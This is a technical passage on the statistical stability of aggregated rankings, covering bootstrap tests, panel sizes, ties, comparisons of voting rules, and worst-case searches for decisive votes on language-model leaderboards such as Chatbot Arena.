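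Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, prove that the ordinary bootstrap has this problem for ranks in general when items are tied or nearly tied. Their remedy is to draw a smaller number of raters, k, that is still large but only a small share of n. The reversal probability becomes Φ(−(m/√n) × √(k/n)), which moves toward 50% for close pairs. With 100 raters and k = 25, it rises from 34% to 42% for a margin of 4. It also rises from 2% to 16% for a margin of 20, so clear majorities look weaker too. Hall and Miller found no universal value for k and suggest tuning it to the data. (Confidence sets for ranks, a later topic, deal with close items more directly.)

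### How many raters are enough

If a share p of the population prefers A, the share in a panel of n independently drawn raters has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, as *Judging with Confidence* (2025) shows for annotators of AI outputs. This is enough to work out how often the panel gets the majority wrong. If 55% of the population prefers A:

- five raters give the wrong majority 41% of the time;
- 100 raters give it about 16% of the time (with ties split evenly);
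- about 270 raters are needed to bring it down to 5%.

Two separate panels of 100 would contradict each other about 27% of the time, because either one could be wrong.

If a share p of raters prefers the leading item in a pair, keeping the risk of error to 5% takes about 2.7 × p(1 − p)/(p − ½)² raters. Halving the lead, p − ½, roughly quadruples the number of raters needed.

When many pairs must all be right, a safe method is to divide the 5% risk by the number of pairs and allow each pair only that much risk. This works even though the same raters judge every pair. The table assumes that all pairs are equally close.

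| Population split | One pair | All 45 pairs of 10 items | All 190 pairs of 20 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 65 | 225 | 290 |
| 55–45 | 270 | 930 | 1,190 |
| 52–48 | 1,690 | 5,840 | 7,500 |

Settling all 190 pairs instead of one takes about 4.4 times as many raters, while settling a 52–48 split instead of a 55–45 split takes more than six times as many. In most lists only a few pairs are this close, so the full-list columns give conservative estimates. Still, a strict order of 20 items from a few dozen raters almost certainly contains some pairs that the panel could not settle.

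These are numbers of raters, not votes. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, a 2026 paper, compared simulations that tracked each rater's habits across items with simulations that did not. Tracking these habits raised the best number of raters from 40 to 100 on a set of chatbot conversations, and from 9 to 20 on a set of toxicity labels.

Studies of real panels often test how many raters it takes for a ranking to settle. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), which ranks speech synthesizers for Indian languages, increased the number of raters until the ranking had a Spearman correlation of at least 0.95 with the ranking from all the data. This took about 200 raters for five systems but only about 100 for seven. The threshold probably explains part of this odd result. Swapping two neighbors lowers the correlation to 0.90 with five systems,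 which is below the threshold, but only to 0.96 with seven. The full ranking also includes the votes of the raters being tested, so the correlation is higher than it would be between rankings from two separate panels.

### What to count

The *inversion rate* is the most direct measure:

inversion rate = pairs ranked strictly both times, but in opposite orders ÷ pairs ranked strictly on the full data.

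If neither ranking has ties, this equals the Kendall tau distance. Many programs report Kendall's correlation instead, which is then 1 − 2 × the inversion rate, so a correlation of 0.9 means that 5% of the pairs are inverted. A common version for rankings with ties is

τ_b = (C − D) ÷ √((N − T₁)(N − T₂)),

where N is the number of pairs, C and D are the numbers of pairs in the same and in opposite orders, and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers tied in each ranking. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, define ranking stability as the average τ_b between the order from all annotators and the orders from random subsets of a fixed size.

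Averages over all pairs can hide instability in the pairs that matter. If ten pairs in a list of 20 items are equally likely to come out in either order and the other 180 never change, the average inversion rate is only 2.6% and the average correlation is 0.95, even though the ranking is uninformative about those ten pairs. Riley and colleagues found that pairs that were easy to tell apart dominated the average correlation in their own data. Their alternative, *Stable Ranking Probability*, is calculated from repeated studies. It is the share of ordered pairs of studies in which every statistically significant difference in the first study has the same direction in the second, so a single reversal makes a pair of studies count as a failure.

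If a decision depends only on the top of the list, the relevant count is how often the top item, or the set of top k items, changes. This can differ greatly from how often the whole order changes. In a second test by Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, with twelve Madrid restaurants, one language model's winner stayed the same in 90% of the redraws of reviewers, but the complete ranking was reproduced in only 0.1% of them. The number of items also matters. In Heilman's simulations, replacing 10% of the votes with random ones changed the Borda winner 21% of the time with three candidates and 26% with four.

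The *disagreement rate* measures something else:

disagreement rate = individual preferences that the order contradicts ÷ (number of raters × number of pairs).

This assumes that every rater has judged every pair. If some preferences are missing, the divisor should be the number of preferences the raters gave. A rater who is indifferent between two items contradicts neither order.

The disagreement rate measures the share of raters' pairwise preferences that an order contradicts, not how easily the order changes. When three raters left the 52-rater panel, two of the three pairs inverted, but the disagreement rate only rose from 42% to 44%. An order can also be stable despite a high disagreement rate. If 10,000 raters split 55–45 on every pair and the majorities all match one order, that order contradicts 45% of their preferences, but a new panel would almost never change it.

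A test with many runs also needs a summary statistic, and the usual ones measure different things. Suppose 90 of 100 runs leave the order unchanged and the other ten each invert 30% of the pairs, as can happen when Kemeny moves a whole block of items. The mean inversion rate is 3%, the median is 0% and the maximum is 30%. The mean estimates the expected inversion rate, the median describes a typical run, and the maximum is the worst run so far. Kadekodi and colleagues call their figure for dropped preferences an average in the main text and a median in the appendix, which would matter in a case like this.

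The maximum also grows with the number of runs. A result with a 1% chance per run turns up at least once in 63% of tests with 100 runs and in nearly all tests with 1,000. The maximum covers only the random changes that were tried, and a deliberate search for influential votes can find much worse results.

### Ties and equally good orders

A strict pair that becomes tied does not count as an inversion, so the inversion rate alone can make a ranking look very stable even when many of its pairs have become ties. When Kadekodi and colleagues dropped 10% of the preferences from the law-school data, MC4 inverted only 0.5% of the pairs but turned 55.8% of them into ties. With 20 schools, that is one inversion and about 106 new ties.

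A test should therefore report three shares of the originally strict pairs, which add up to 100%: those that kept their order, those that inverted and those that became tied. It should also report the share of original ties that became strict. A correlation cannot replace these figures. If half of the pairs become tied and none invert, τ_b is 0.71, the same value as when no pairs are tied and about 15% are inverted.

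Ties for first place also need a rule. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues count a winner that falls into a tie for first place as having kept its position, and warn that this favors methods that produce many ties. When several models tie in a resample, *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) instead gives each an equal share of every position they occupy together.

The rule for settling split labels can decide the result. *Whose Gold?* (2026) tried several such rules on rankings of six language models based on labels from crowdworkers and from experts. One hypothetical rule lowered the Kendall correlation to 0.467, which means four of the 15 model pairs are in opposite orders if there are no ties. The same rule with the two answers exchanged left the ranking unchanged. The paper attributes the drop to an imbalance between the two answer positions, not to the annotators.

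Kemeny's ties are harder to see, because the solver prints only one of the best orders. In the earlier example with 101 raters and five items, there were ten best orders after one rater left, and the inversion rate ranged from 0% to 60% depending on which one the solver printed. Tied pairs can be found by forcing each pair into the opposite order and solving again. If the number of contradicted preferences does not rise, the pair counts as tied. When this takes too long, the alternative is to fix the tie-break and the random seed, and to state that the result depends on them.

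Liang and colleagues define stability for methods that return a set of possible orders. They leave out one data point at a time and count the result as stable if the old and new sets share at least one order. This avoids penalizing an arbitrary choice between equally good orders, but it is lenient, since a method that always returned every possible order would pass. A stability test should therefore report the size of the set along with the result.

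### A procedure to follow

This version suits a panel that someone recruited from a larger population:

1. Before running anything, write down the exact rule, its settings and tie-breaks, and the result that would change the decision, such as a new top three in more than 5% of runs.
2. Run the software several times on the unchanged data, with the raters and items in a different sequence each time. Any difference comes from ties or from the solver, so deal with it first.
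3. Leave out each rater once and note anyone whose absence changes the decision.
4. Draw at least 1,000 bootstrap panels of whole raters, each with all of their judgments. Use the same panels for every rule, and check that each still has data on every item. With 1,000 panels, a reversal rate near 30% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points.
5. For each panel, record the shares of pairs kept, inverted and newly tied, and whether the top item or the top k changed. Report the mean, the median and the 95th percentile, with the number of panels.
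6. For every pair that matters to the decision, report how often it inverted or became tied, and compare the inversions with Φ(−m/√n). If the order inverts much more often than the majority should, the comparisons with other items are responsible, and collecting more votes on that pair alone may not help.

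## Running random tests and comparing the rules

Kadekodi and colleagues ran the same random test on all four rules, using five data sets. They dropped 10% of the individual preferences at random, ran each rule again and counted the inverted pairs, and did this 100 times. Then they repeated the test, flipping preferences instead of dropping them.

| Data set | Raters | Items | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
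| NBA Coach of the Year, 2021 | 100 sports journalists | 7 | 21 |
| Seasons of the TV show *Survivor* | 6 fans | 39 | 741 |
| US law schools | 5 published rankings | 20 | 190 |
| Computer science departments | 5 research subfields | 175 | 15,225 |
| Types of sushi | 5,000 people in Japan | 10 | 45 |

Each journalist named only a top three from the seven coaches, so a ballot contains no information about how the other four compare with each other, which is six of the 21 pairs (28.6%). For the computer science departments, the "raters" are five rankings by research output, each covering one subfield, such as computer vision.

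The next table gives the share of pairs inverted, first after drops and then after flips.

| Data set | Borda | Copeland | MC4 | Kemeny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA coaches | 4.8% / 19.0% | 4.8% / 19.0% | 0.0% / 19.0% | 4.8% / 14.3% |
| *Survivor* seasons | 1.3% / 2.6% | 0.8% / 1.8% | 0.8% / 3.1% | 0.9% / 1.6% |
| Law schools | 1.6% / 3.7% | 1.1% / 2.6% | 0.5% / 2.6% | 29.5% / 45.8% |
| Computer science departments | 0.8% / 3.1% | 0.8% / 1.7% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 9.0% / 11.1% (heuristic) |
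| Sushi | 0.0% / 2.2% | 0.0% / 2.2% | 2.2% / 11.1% | 2.2% / 11.1% |

Percentages make the short lists look less stable than they are. In the NBA ranking, 4.8% is one pair of 21, and in the sushi ranking, 2.2% is one pair of 45. On *Survivor*, the drops inverted six to ten of 741 pairs, depending on the rule. On the law schools, Borda inverted three pairs, Copeland two, MC4 one and Kemeny 56. The Kemeny figure needs separate treatment. In the same experiment, a tiered method that leaves disputed pairs unordered produced no inversions.

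Apart from Kemeny's results on the law schools and the departments, the rules differ by only a few pairs on the four shorter lists, and their order changes from one data set to the next. MC4 has or ties for the lowest rate after drops on four data sets, but it ties for the highest on sushi.

### What the percentages measure

The drop figures are almost certainly medians, as the appendix defines them, not averages. Every drop figure for the NBA and sushi rankings corresponds to exactly zero or one pair, whereas averages over 100 runs would almost always have fallen in between. So a 0.0% in the table means that at least half of the runs had no inversions, but the rest may have had some.

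The figures for flips come from the worst of 100 runs. Kadekodi and colleagues label them "adversarial", but the flips were random, not chosen to do damage, so a deliberate attack could do more damage than these figures show. The flip figures also cannot be compared directly with the drop figures, because a flip changes a margin more than a drop does, and the table gives the worst run for flips but a typical run for drops.

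A larger limitation is that the test drops preferences but keeps every rater. When five rankings split 3–2 on a pair and each preference has a 10% chance of being dropped, the majority reverses 2.3% of the time and becomes a tie 20% of the time. If a tester instead draws five whole rankings with replacement (a bootstrap panel), the majority reverses 32% of the time. For a pair that six fans split 4–2, the chance of a reversal is 0.3% with dropped preferences and 10% with a bootstrap panel. The low rates in the table therefore reflect a much milder change than a new panel, and the difference is greatest on the three data sets with five or six raters.

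### MC4's low rates hide ties

After the drops on *Survivor*, MC4 inverted only 0.8% of the pairs (about six) but turned 80% of them (about 593) into ties. Only about a fifth of the pairs kept their order, compared with about 99% under Borda and Copeland. After the flips, up to 89.5% of the pairs became ties. More than half of the strict pairs in the law-school ranking also became ties.

The computer science departments probably followed the same pattern, although the appendix seems to list the MC4 figure in the wrong row. It gives 94.4% as the share of pairs that went from tied to strict, but MC4's original order had 170 levels for 175 departments, so at most 15 of the 15,225 pairs were tied. The 94.4% almost certainly belongs in the row for strict pairs that became tied. If so, MC4's inversion rate of 0.1%, the lowest nonzero figure in the table, comes from lists in which most of the departments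 had become tied.

Kadekodi and colleagues do not explain the ties, but the counts suggest that most items may have had the same score. If all but four of the 39 seasons had the same score, 595 pairs would be tied, or 80% of the total. If all but five of the 175 departments had the same score, 94.4% of pairs would be tied. MC4's random walk spends most of its time at the top items, so the software may have rounded the other weights to zero.

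### Kemeny's law-school result cannot be right

Kemeny's order of the law schools contradicts 4.1% of the individual preferences, or 39 of the 950 (five rankings of 190 pairs). Any order contradicts at least two preferences on a pair that splits 3–2, so at most 19 pairs can be that close. The median run inverted 56 pairs, so close pairs cannot account for the result.

A little more arithmetic shows that no set of drops could have produced it:

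1. The five rankings contain 280 preferences about the 56 inverted pairs.
2. At most 39 of these go against the original Kemeny order, so at least 241 support it.
3. Dropping 10% of all the preferences removes 95. Even if every one of them came from those 241, at least 146 would remain in support of the original order, against at most 39 for the new one.

The original order therefore fits the reduced data much better than its replacement, so the replacement cannot be a Kemeny order. The flip figure fails the same check. It corresponds to 87 pairs and 435 preferences, of which at least 396 support the original order. After 95 flips, at least 301 would still support it and at most 134 would oppose it.

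The same reasoning gives a general limit for complete rankings without ties. If the software finds a true Kemeny order both times, then

inversion rate after drops ≤ share of preferences dropped + 2 × disagreement rate.

For flips, the share counts twice. On the law schools, the limits are 18.2% for drops and 28.2% for flips, even with the most damaging changes, but the reported figures are 29.5% and 45.8%. Anyone testing Kemeny software can use this limit to catch errors, though it is only informative when the raters mostly agree.

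Kadekodi and colleagues do not explain the figure. Ties between equally good orders are not the cause, because an order that was equally good on the full data could differ from the original in at most 15 pairs. The appendix lists identical law-school figures for an exact solver and a heuristic. If these came from separate runs, the fault probably lies in something the two methods share, such as the code that handles missing comparisons. Either way, the result is not evidence that Kemeny is unstable. On *Survivor*, with one more rater and almost twice as many items, Kemeny inverted about as few pairs as the other rules.

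The 9.0% for the computer science departments has a different weakness. The heuristic did not find a true Kemeny order, because its order contradicts 13.7% of the preferences and Borda's contradicts only 12.3%, or about 1,070 fewer. The heuristic improves an order step by step and can stop before it reaches the best one. Small changes to the data may have made it stop at a different order, in which case the 9.0% reflects the heuristic's search more than the Kemeny rule.

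### A stable order that many raters disagree with

The sushi ranking shows that a stable order can still contradict many of the individual preferences. In the median run, dropping 10% of the preferences inverted no pairs under Borda. Borda's order contradicts 42.6% of the individual preferences, as do the orders from the other three rules. A random order would contradict about 50%.

The order is stable because 5,000 people took part. On an average pair, 57.4% of them prefer the higher-ranked item, a lead of about 740 votes. Dropping 10% of the votes at random shrinks that lead by a tenth on average, with a standard deviation of only about 21 votes. But in a panel of five people from the same population, the majority would prefer the lower-ranked item on a typical pair 36% of the time.

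For the law schools, by contrast, Borda's order contradicts only 4.7% of the preferences, but the median run inverted three pairs because there were only five rankings.

The sushi data also show how little some of the differences between the rules mean. The majorities form a complete order with no cycles, so Copeland, Kemeny and MC4 all return it. The closest pair appears to be split 2,501 to 2,499, and dropping 10% of the votes reverses a split like that about 46% of the time. If nothing else changed, the median would be zero pairs when this happened in 49 of the 100 runs and one pair when it happened in 51. The gap between Copeland's 0.0% and Kemeny's 2.2% can therefore easily be chance, provided that each rule was run on its own random samples. (The split comes from the appendix, which gives 0.4998 as the largest share of raters that the order overrules on any pair. The main text gives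 0.48, but that would mean a lead of 200 votes, which random drops would almost never reverse.)

### Which rule keeps its winner?

Other researchers have asked whether one rule is generally more stable than the rest. Most looked at the winner rather than the whole ranking.

In *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners*, Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues (2022) compared Copeland and Borda with three other rules, including Plurality, which picks the candidate with the most first places. They generated elections with 100 voters and 10 candidates, whose ballots varied around a common order. Then they replaced each ballot with a random one that was usually similar to it. A new ballot was less likely the more swaps of neighboring candidates it took to reach it from the old one. They increased the random changes until the original winner won less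 than half of the time.

Changing the winner took the most noise under Copeland, less under Borda, and the least under Plurality. The differences were largest when the original ballots were completely random. In that case, it took about 9 swaps per ballot, out of a possible 45, to change the Copeland and Borda winners, and about 4.5 to change the Plurality winner. Boehmer and colleagues suggest that rules are more robust when they use the whole ballot, because a rule that counts only first places can miss a strong candidate who is second on many ballots.

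Boehmer and colleagues do not treat robustness as always desirable. In one variant, about half of the voters rank the candidates in one order and the rest rank them in exactly the reverse order, so a few votes decide which group is larger. Copeland and Borda winners were much less robust in this case. The researchers count this in the rules' favor, because a winner who depends on such a small difference ought to look fragile.

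Their analysis of real data includes 38 seasons of the Formula 1 World Championship, with the races as voters and the drivers as candidates. The championship uses a points system similar to Borda but gives points only to the top finishers. In 2007, the champion finished one point ahead of two rivals. With an average of five random swaps between neighboring finishers over the whole season, the champion lost the title 22% of the time. With a single random swap, the champion lost it 5.6% of the time.

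The points lead was an imperfect guide to how secure a title was. The 2008 champion also won by one point but remained the most likely winner with a lot of noise. The 1988 champion won by three points, but a rival became the more likely winner with only a little noise. The earlier paper *On the Robustness of Winners* (Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2020) found the same weak link between leads and robustness in generated elections under Plurality and Borda.

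The robustness of a winner can depend more on the data than on the voting rule. Boehmer and colleagues measure noise on a scale from 0, which leaves the ballots unchanged, to 1, which makes them completely random. On average, a Formula 1 champion's chance of winning fell below 50% at a noise level of 0.36. In elections for 1,317 Polish city councils, which used Plurality, the average threshold for the party with the most seats was 0.78, excluding 124 ties. Plurality did worst on generated elections but produced the more robust winners here because most of the real contests were less close.

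### The conjecture that Borda is the most stable

Heilman comes to a different conclusion about Borda and Copeland. Heilman's conjecture is that, in elections with many voters, Borda is the rule most likely to keep its winner after random errors. It applies under these conditions:

- Every voter picks a ranking completely at random, independently of the others.
- No single voter has much influence on the result.
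- Every candidate has the same chance of winning.
- A candidate who loses to every other candidate by a majority can never win.
- Each error replaces a whole ballot with a random one.

The fourth condition is needed because Plurality can violate it and is just as stable as Borda when there are very many voters. Copeland and Kemeny both satisfy the condition, so the conjecture implies that neither can be more stable than Borda in this setting. Heilman also ran simulations, which support the conjecture when there is little noise. The table shows how often the winner changed.

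| Rule | 3 candidates, 1% of ballots replaced | 3 candidates, 10% replaced | 4 candidates, 1% replaced | 4 candidates, 10% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 6.6% | 21.4% | 8.4% | 25.5% |
| Kemeny | 7.1% | 21.5% | 9.1% | 27.3% |
| Copeland | 11.7% | 24.3% | 15.9% | 31.2% |

Borda's advantage over Kemeny is tiny with three candidates and somewhat larger with four. Copeland is clearly the least stable of the three.

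Mathematicians have proved part of the conjecture. Heilman showed that it follows from an older one, which states that Plurality is the most stable rule when voters name a single favorite. A proof of the older conjecture at a given noise level therefore also proves the Borda conjecture at that level. In 2023, *Three Candidate Plurality is Stablest for Correlations at most 1/10* proved the older conjecture for three candidates when the correlation between original and altered votes is below 0.1. *Sharp Hardness for MAX-3-CUT and Quantum MAX-CUT* (2026) extended the range to 0.4.

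In Heilman's model, the correlation is 1 minus the share of ballots replaced, so at a correlation of 0.4, random ballots replace 60% of the originals. The proofs therefore apply to elections in which most ballots have been replaced. A stability test would normally replace 1% to 10% of ballots, and for that range the evidence still comes from simulations. The cases with four or more candidates remain open (Heilman 2026, *On the Propeller Conjecture*).

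Even a full proof of the conjecture would have little bearing on most real panels, because the conjecture assumes that every ranking is equally likely, and real raters usually agree to some extent. Under that assumption, the population has no shared preference for a rule to recover, and the winner is whoever happened to get a few more votes. The conjecture also concerns only the winner, so it does not show which rule best preserves the rest of the list.

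### Why the studies disagree

Goibert and colleagues treat Borda and Kemeny as two versions of the same idea, since both pick the order closest to the raters' rankings but measure distance differently. In their four-item example, none of Borda, Kemeny and a third method was the hardest for an attacker to move at every distance. However, they plotted only a lower limit on the amount of altered data for Borda and the third method, so the comparison suggests this result but doesn't prove it.

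The four studies tested different things:

| Study | Data | Change | What had to stay the same | Most stable rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadekodi and colleagues | Five real data sets | Single preferences dropped or flipped | The whole order | No consistent leader |
| Boehmer and colleagues | Generated ballots, mostly with a common order | Neighbors swapped | The winner | Copeland, then Borda |
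| Heilman | Completely random ballots | Whole ballots replaced | The winner | Borda (level with Plurality) |
| Goibert and colleagues | One collection of rankings of four items | The most damaging change | The whole order | None |

Part of the disagreement comes from the type of noise. Swaps mostly affect items that a rater placed close together. If a rater ranks A first and B last in a list of 20, a single swap reduces A's Borda lead over B by at most one point. Replacing that ballot with a random one reduces the lead by 19 points on average.

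Ties probably explain much of the disagreement about Copeland. Boehmer and colleagues measured robustness only for elections that began with a single winner, and they counted that candidate as still winning if it later tied for first place. Both choices help Copeland, which produces many ties. Heilman's simulations seem to have done the opposite. In a large random election with three candidates, the majorities form a cycle about 9% of the time, and Copeland then ties all three. If these ties are broken at random both before and after the errors, the winner changes in two thirds of these cases. This adds about six percentage points to how often Copeland's winner changes, slightly more than the gap between Copeland and Kemeny when 1% of the ballots are replaced.

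This evidence does not justify choosing any of the four rules for its general stability. Boehmer and colleagues did not test Kemeny, and neither they nor Heilman tested MC4. Only Kadekodi and colleagues tested the whole order under all four rules, and the differences they found were mostly small or came from ties and a faulty figure. To find out which rule is steadier on a particular panel, a tester has to run the rules on that panel with the same changes and treatment of ties.

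### Removing annotators instead of preferences

Several studies from 2026 remove or resample whole annotators, which is closer to changing the panel. One study of aesthetic rankings left out annotators one at a time. The leave-one-out correlation was 0.975 when annotators compared items in pairs and 0.953 when they judged each item separately, so pairwise comparison gave a slightly steadier ranking in that study.

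Correlations this high are less impressive than they look because the two panels are almost identical. Suppose 40 annotators give every item a random score, so the items have no true order. If the items are ranked by average score, leaving out one annotator reverses the order of only about 5% of the pairs, which gives a Kendall correlation of about 0.90 between the two rankings.

The same applies to the random subsets of annotators in STABLEVAL. If the scores were random, a subset with half of the annotators would invert about 25% of the pairs, for a Kendall correlation of about 0.50. A subset with 90% of the annotators would invert about 10%, for a correlation of about 0.80. A stability score from subsets is therefore hard to interpret without the subset size. Testers can find the baseline for their own data by shuffling each annotator's scores among the items and rerunning the test.

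Redrawing raters with replacement is a harsher test. In the London restaurant study by Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, the winner did not reliably stay the same even with 132 reviewers. Kadekodi and colleagues tested five rankings, three of which came from only five or six raters.

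## Testing the worst case: how few votes decide an order

Random tests estimate how often an order changes by chance. A worst-case test searches for the smallest set of votes whose removal or change would alter the order, however unlikely those votes are to be picked at random. The two kinds of test can give very different results. Suppose 10,000 raters split 5,100 to 4,900 on a pair. Removing a random 2% of them will almost never reverse the majority, but removing 201 raters from the winning side, also about 2% of the total, always will.

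The worst case matters most when something other than chance may decide which votes are in the data. Someone might add votes to promote a product, or a prize might depend on a few disputed ballots. An unusual group may also be overrepresented among a site's visitors, in which case a more typical panel would lack some votes that all lean the same way. A random test misses this because it removes votes from every group evenly.

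A worst-case test can also exaggerate how unstable a ranking is. Any near-tie fails it, even when the two items are so similar that their order hardly matters. The share of votes that must be removed to change the order depends on how evenly the raters split, not on how many voted. For a 51–49 split, it is about 2% whether 10,000 people voted or a million, although a million votes leave no real doubt about the majority.

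### Finding the smallest set by hand

For Borda, a spreadsheet is enough to calculate exactly how few raters must be removed to reverse a given pair. The method is to list how many points each rater adds to the leader's margin, then remove raters, largest contribution first, until the margin turns negative. An order cannot change unless two neighbors swap or tie, so checking the n − 1 neighboring pairs covers the whole list.

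In the 52-rater example, A leads B by one point, and 35 raters each add one point to that lead. Removing one of them ties A and B, and removing two puts B ahead. B leads C by four points, and no rater adds more than one point to that lead, so reversing their order requires removing five raters.

Borda scores give a lower limit on how many raters must be removed to reverse the order of two items, even without the individual rankings. Each rater adds at most n − 1 points to the gap between two items, so reversing a gap of g points requires removing more than g/(n − 1) raters. A leads C by five points in a list of three items, so at least three raters must be removed. Three is enough because 19 raters each add two points to the gap, and removing three of them puts C ahead by one point.

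Under Copeland and MC4, the ranking cannot change until enough raters leave to tie or reverse a pairwise majority. The smallest margin here is 14, so at least 14 raters must leave. If 14 of the 17 raters who rank B, C, A leave, A and C tie, and both rules put A first.

For Kemeny, the test compares how many rater preferences the winning order and each rival order contradict. One rater's departure can change the difference between these two totals by at most the number of pairs on which the orders differ. The order A, B, C contradicts four fewer preferences than B, C, A, and the two orders differ on two pairs. Two departures can therefore produce at most a tie, and a reversal takes at least three.

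| Rule | Result with all 52 raters | Departures needed for any change | Departures needed to reverse a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | A, B, C | 1 | 2 |
| Kemeny | A, B, C | 2 | 3 |
| Copeland | Three-way tie | 14 | No strict pairs to reverse |
| MC4 | Three-way tie | 14 | No strict pairs to reverse |

Changing the Copeland and MC4 results requires removing the most raters, but both results are ties. Removing only a few raters can change Borda's order, even when they aren't the worst-case choice. If two randomly chosen raters leave, B overtakes A 45% of the time, because A's lead is narrow and most of the panel contributes to it.

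Reversing an order takes fewer raters if they change their rankings instead of leaving. One rater who switches from A, B, C to B, A, C takes a point from A and gives one to B, which is enough to reverse A and B under Borda. Under Copeland, seven raters who swap A and C can turn the majority between A and C into a tie.

### How far a small change can move the order

A count of decisive raters does not show how much of the order they change. Goibert and colleagues measure both with a *breakdown function*. For each Kendall tau distance δ, it gives the smallest shift in the distribution of rankings that moves the result at least that far:

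ε\*(δ) = the smallest ε for which some distribution q, no further than ε from the original p, gives d(T(p), T(q)) ≥ δ.

Here T(p) is the order the rule returns for the distribution p, and d is the Kendall tau distance. In their bounds, each replacement counts twice, once for the ranking removed and once for the ranking added, so a shift of 4% means replacing 2% of the rankings.

Calculating this function exactly is difficult, so Goibert and colleagues prove limits on it. Their upper limit for Kemeny comes from a simple attack that moves weight from the winning order to its exact reverse. A rater who agreed with the winning order on every pair now disagrees on every pair, and no other change to a single ranking counts more against that order.

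The cost follows from a short calculation. Suppose a rival order differs from the winner on a share d of the pairs, and contradicts a share g more of the individual preferences. Moving a share x of the raters to the reverse order reduces the rival's handicap by 2dx. The rival therefore catches up when x = g/(2d), which is a shift of ε = g/d. (The full bound also requires the rival to beat every order closer to the winner, and then takes the cheapest rival.)

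In the 52-rater example, the order B, C, A contradicts four more of the 156 preferences than A, B, C does, and the two orders differ on two of the three pairs. This gives x = (4/156) ÷ (4/3), or one rater in 52. If one rater switches from A, B, C to C, B, A, the two leading orders tie. If a second rater does the same, B, C, A wins, inverting two of the three pairs.

The attack works only if enough raters ranked the items in exactly the winning order. With three or four items, some raters usually did, but with 20 items there may be none, in which case this limit does not apply.

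In the earlier four-item example, where a shift of under 5% inverted more than half of the pairs, the attacker replaces fewer than one ranking in 40.

An aggregated order is easiest to change where two items are nearly tied, because the handicap g can be tiny. If 51% of raters prefer C to D and the two are neighbors in the order, changing just over 1% of the rankings is enough to swap them. Where nearly all raters held one of two orders that differed by a single swap of neighbors, the breakdown function was very low for that swap but much higher for any larger change.

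Any near-tie fails a worst-case test, so it helps to read the whole function. If a few votes can swap two items, the items may just be about equal. It is more serious if a few votes can invert half the list, and a single count of decisive votes doesn't distinguish the two cases.

### Searching for decisive votes in a large data set

Public leaderboards of language models have too many votes for hand calculation, and each vote usually covers only one pair. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and choose the better one. The site ranks the models with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which is not one of the four rules in the earlier sections. It gives each item a score and assumes that

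probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Software then finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. An item's score depends on its results against every opponent, so Bradley–Terry is closer to Borda than to Copeland. Arena counts a tie as half a win for each side.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, developed a quick way to search such data for decisive votes. Trying every combination is out of the question, since 57,477 votes already contain about 1.65 billion different pairs of votes. To test whether the top k models can change, the method works as follows:

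1. Fit the scores to all the votes. List every pair with one model inside the top k and one outside, starting with the smallest gap.
2. For each vote, estimate how much the gap would change without it. A formula based on the fitted scores gives this estimate, so there is no need to refit the model thousands of times.
3. Drop the votes that do most to keep the current leader ahead, up to a fixed share of the data, such as 1%.
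4. Fit the scores again without those votes and check whether the two models have changed places.
5. If they have not, go on to the next pair.

A vote has more influence when its result is surprising. Surprise is the difference between the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the probability of a win under the fitted scores. A loss to an equal opponent has a surprise of 0.5, while a loss to an opponent the model should beat 90% of the time has a surprise of 0.9, so dropping the second loss helps the model almost twice as much.

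Any reversal the method finds is certain, because step 4 recalculates the ranking exactly. If it finds none, a small decisive set may still exist. The method adds up the estimated effects of single votes, so it can miss a group of votes that each look unimportant alone but would have a large effect if removed together.

### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang and colleagues ran the check on seven sets of votes about language models and on two sports data sets. The table shows how many votes or games they had to drop to change first place.

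| Data set | Judges | Dropped | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | (game results) | 17 | 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 | 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | People | 28 | 29,845 | 0.094% |
| WebDev Arena (web development) | People | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (models with web search) | People | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
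| MT-bench (80 set questions) | Language model | 40 | 2,400 | 1.67% |
| ATP tennis | (match results) | 6 | 278 | 2.16% |
| MT-bench | People, mostly graduate students | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74% |

On Chatbot Arena, the top two models were both preview versions of GPT-4. The two decisive votes were losses by the runner-up to much weaker models. In one, a user asked how to package Python classes so that others could install them, and preferred the answer from Vicuna-13b, which was short and broke off early. In the other, a computer science student asked for challenging C++ projects and preferred a list from StripedHyena-Nous-7B, ranked 45th, although many of its ideas had little to do with C++. (The paper gives conflicting accounts of which GPT-4 version was in first place. Since dropping a model's losses helps that model, both losses must belong to the one that moved up.)

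Huang and colleagues asked a later model, GPT-5.1, to compare the answers, and it judged GPT-4's clearly better both times. The votes were not necessarily mistakes, since the two users may have had reasons for them. The check was also likely to find odd votes, because more surprising votes have more influence. The leader had surprising losses too, and dropping those would have widened its lead, so deleting only the votes that the check finds would bias the ranking.

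Changing the top three models required dropping 29 votes, changing the top five required dropping three, and changing either the top ten or the top 20 required dropping only one. The number depended on how close the two models on either side of the cutoff were.

When Huang and colleagues dropped a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, the leader changed in 23 of 100 runs. That rate corresponds to a lead of about 0.07 standard errors under the earlier formula for dropped votes. A bootstrap would reverse a lead that small about 47% of the time. The top two models were practically tied, and an ordinary bootstrap would have shown this without a search for decisive votes.

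In the other eight data sets, the leader stayed first in all 100 random drops. This is limited evidence of stability, because dropping 1% of the data is a mild change. A lead of a quarter of a standard error would survive more than 99% of such drops, but about 40% of bootstrap resamples would reverse it.

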